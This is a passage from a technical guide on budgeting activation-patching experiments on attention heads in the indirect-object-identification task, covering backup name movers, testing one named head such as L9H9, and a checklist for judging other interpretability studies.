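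Ordinary runs already show where each head attends, so the researchers can group the 20 heads by attention pattern without further patching. With five groups, patching each group and each pair of groups takes 15 × 738 = 11,070 passes, compared with 140,220 for all pairs of heads. If individual pairs matter, the researchers can use 100 prompts per pair, which takes 19,000 passes. The intervals for the S-inhibition pairs would then be at most about ±0.10, narrow enough to detect the strongest interactions (−0.50 and +0.63) but not the weak ones.

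Backup heads need another test. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers with mean ablation, the logit difference fell by only 5%. In the later measurements, the separate noising effects of those heads add up to 0.20, or about 6% of the clean logit difference. The comparison is rough because the replacement values differ, but it suggests that comparing the heads' joint effect with the sum of their separate effects would not reveal the backup heads. Knocking out the name movers does change the importance of the *other* heads. This change can be measured by leaving the name movers patched and sweeping the remaining 141 heads on 100 pairs, which takes 14,100 passes.

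The full sweep is practical on a model this small, and it removes the need to check rejected heads. The method that uses less compute becomes worthwhile when the same study covers many tasks, or when the model or the number of components is much larger.

### One named head

The plan is much simpler if the group only wants to test a single head it named in advance, such as L9H9. Patching that head on 738 pairs takes 1,476 stored runs and 738 patched passes, or 2,214 forward passes in total. Patching it in both directions takes 2,952, the same as the gradient screen, counting each backward pass as two forward passes. For the same computation, the group gets two measured effects and their interaction instead of an estimate.

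It can also use far fewer prompts. Given the published spread, about 44 prompt pairs would be enough to estimate L9H9's noising effect to within 0.18. The denoising effect varies about twice as much from prompt to prompt, so it needs about 169 pairs for the same precision. Running both directions on 169 pairs takes 676 passes.

This case needs no design theory, because the group can make the intervention itself and no alternative takes fewer passes.

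The same reasoning applies when the candidates are a few named heads. The screen's backward pass takes as much computation as patching two heads on the same prompts, and the stored runs for a fresh set of prompts take as much as patching two more. A screen on fresh prompts therefore saves computation only if it removes more than four candidate heads, not counting the computation for any checks on the rejected heads.

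### Judging someone else's study

- **Is the effect fully specified?** Look for the metric, the prompts, the replacement value, the token positions and the direction of patching.
- **Which numbers come from real patches?** Gradient scores and regression weights can justify a shortlist, but the reported effects should be measured ones.
- **Did the researchers choose and measure on different prompts?** If not, their intervals should allow for every component they tested, including the ones they don't mention.
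- **What happened to the rejected components?** In the IOI tests of Zhang and Nanda, patching heads one at a time and keeping those more than two standard deviations from the mean found only one of the three name movers by logit difference. A head's absence from a list is weak evidence that it has no role.
- **Does a claim about a circuit rest on more than preserved behaviour?** Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for their 26-head circuit. Yet it was easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Even for the 26-head circuit, a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart.
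- **Are there controls?** *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated states and testing on held-out families of prompts. If an unrelated patch has a similar effect, the intervention may simply be damaging the model.
- **Does the claimed saving include everything?** Backward passes, stored runs, tuning and checks on rejected components all belong in the total, and the comparison should be with a sweep on the same number of prompts.
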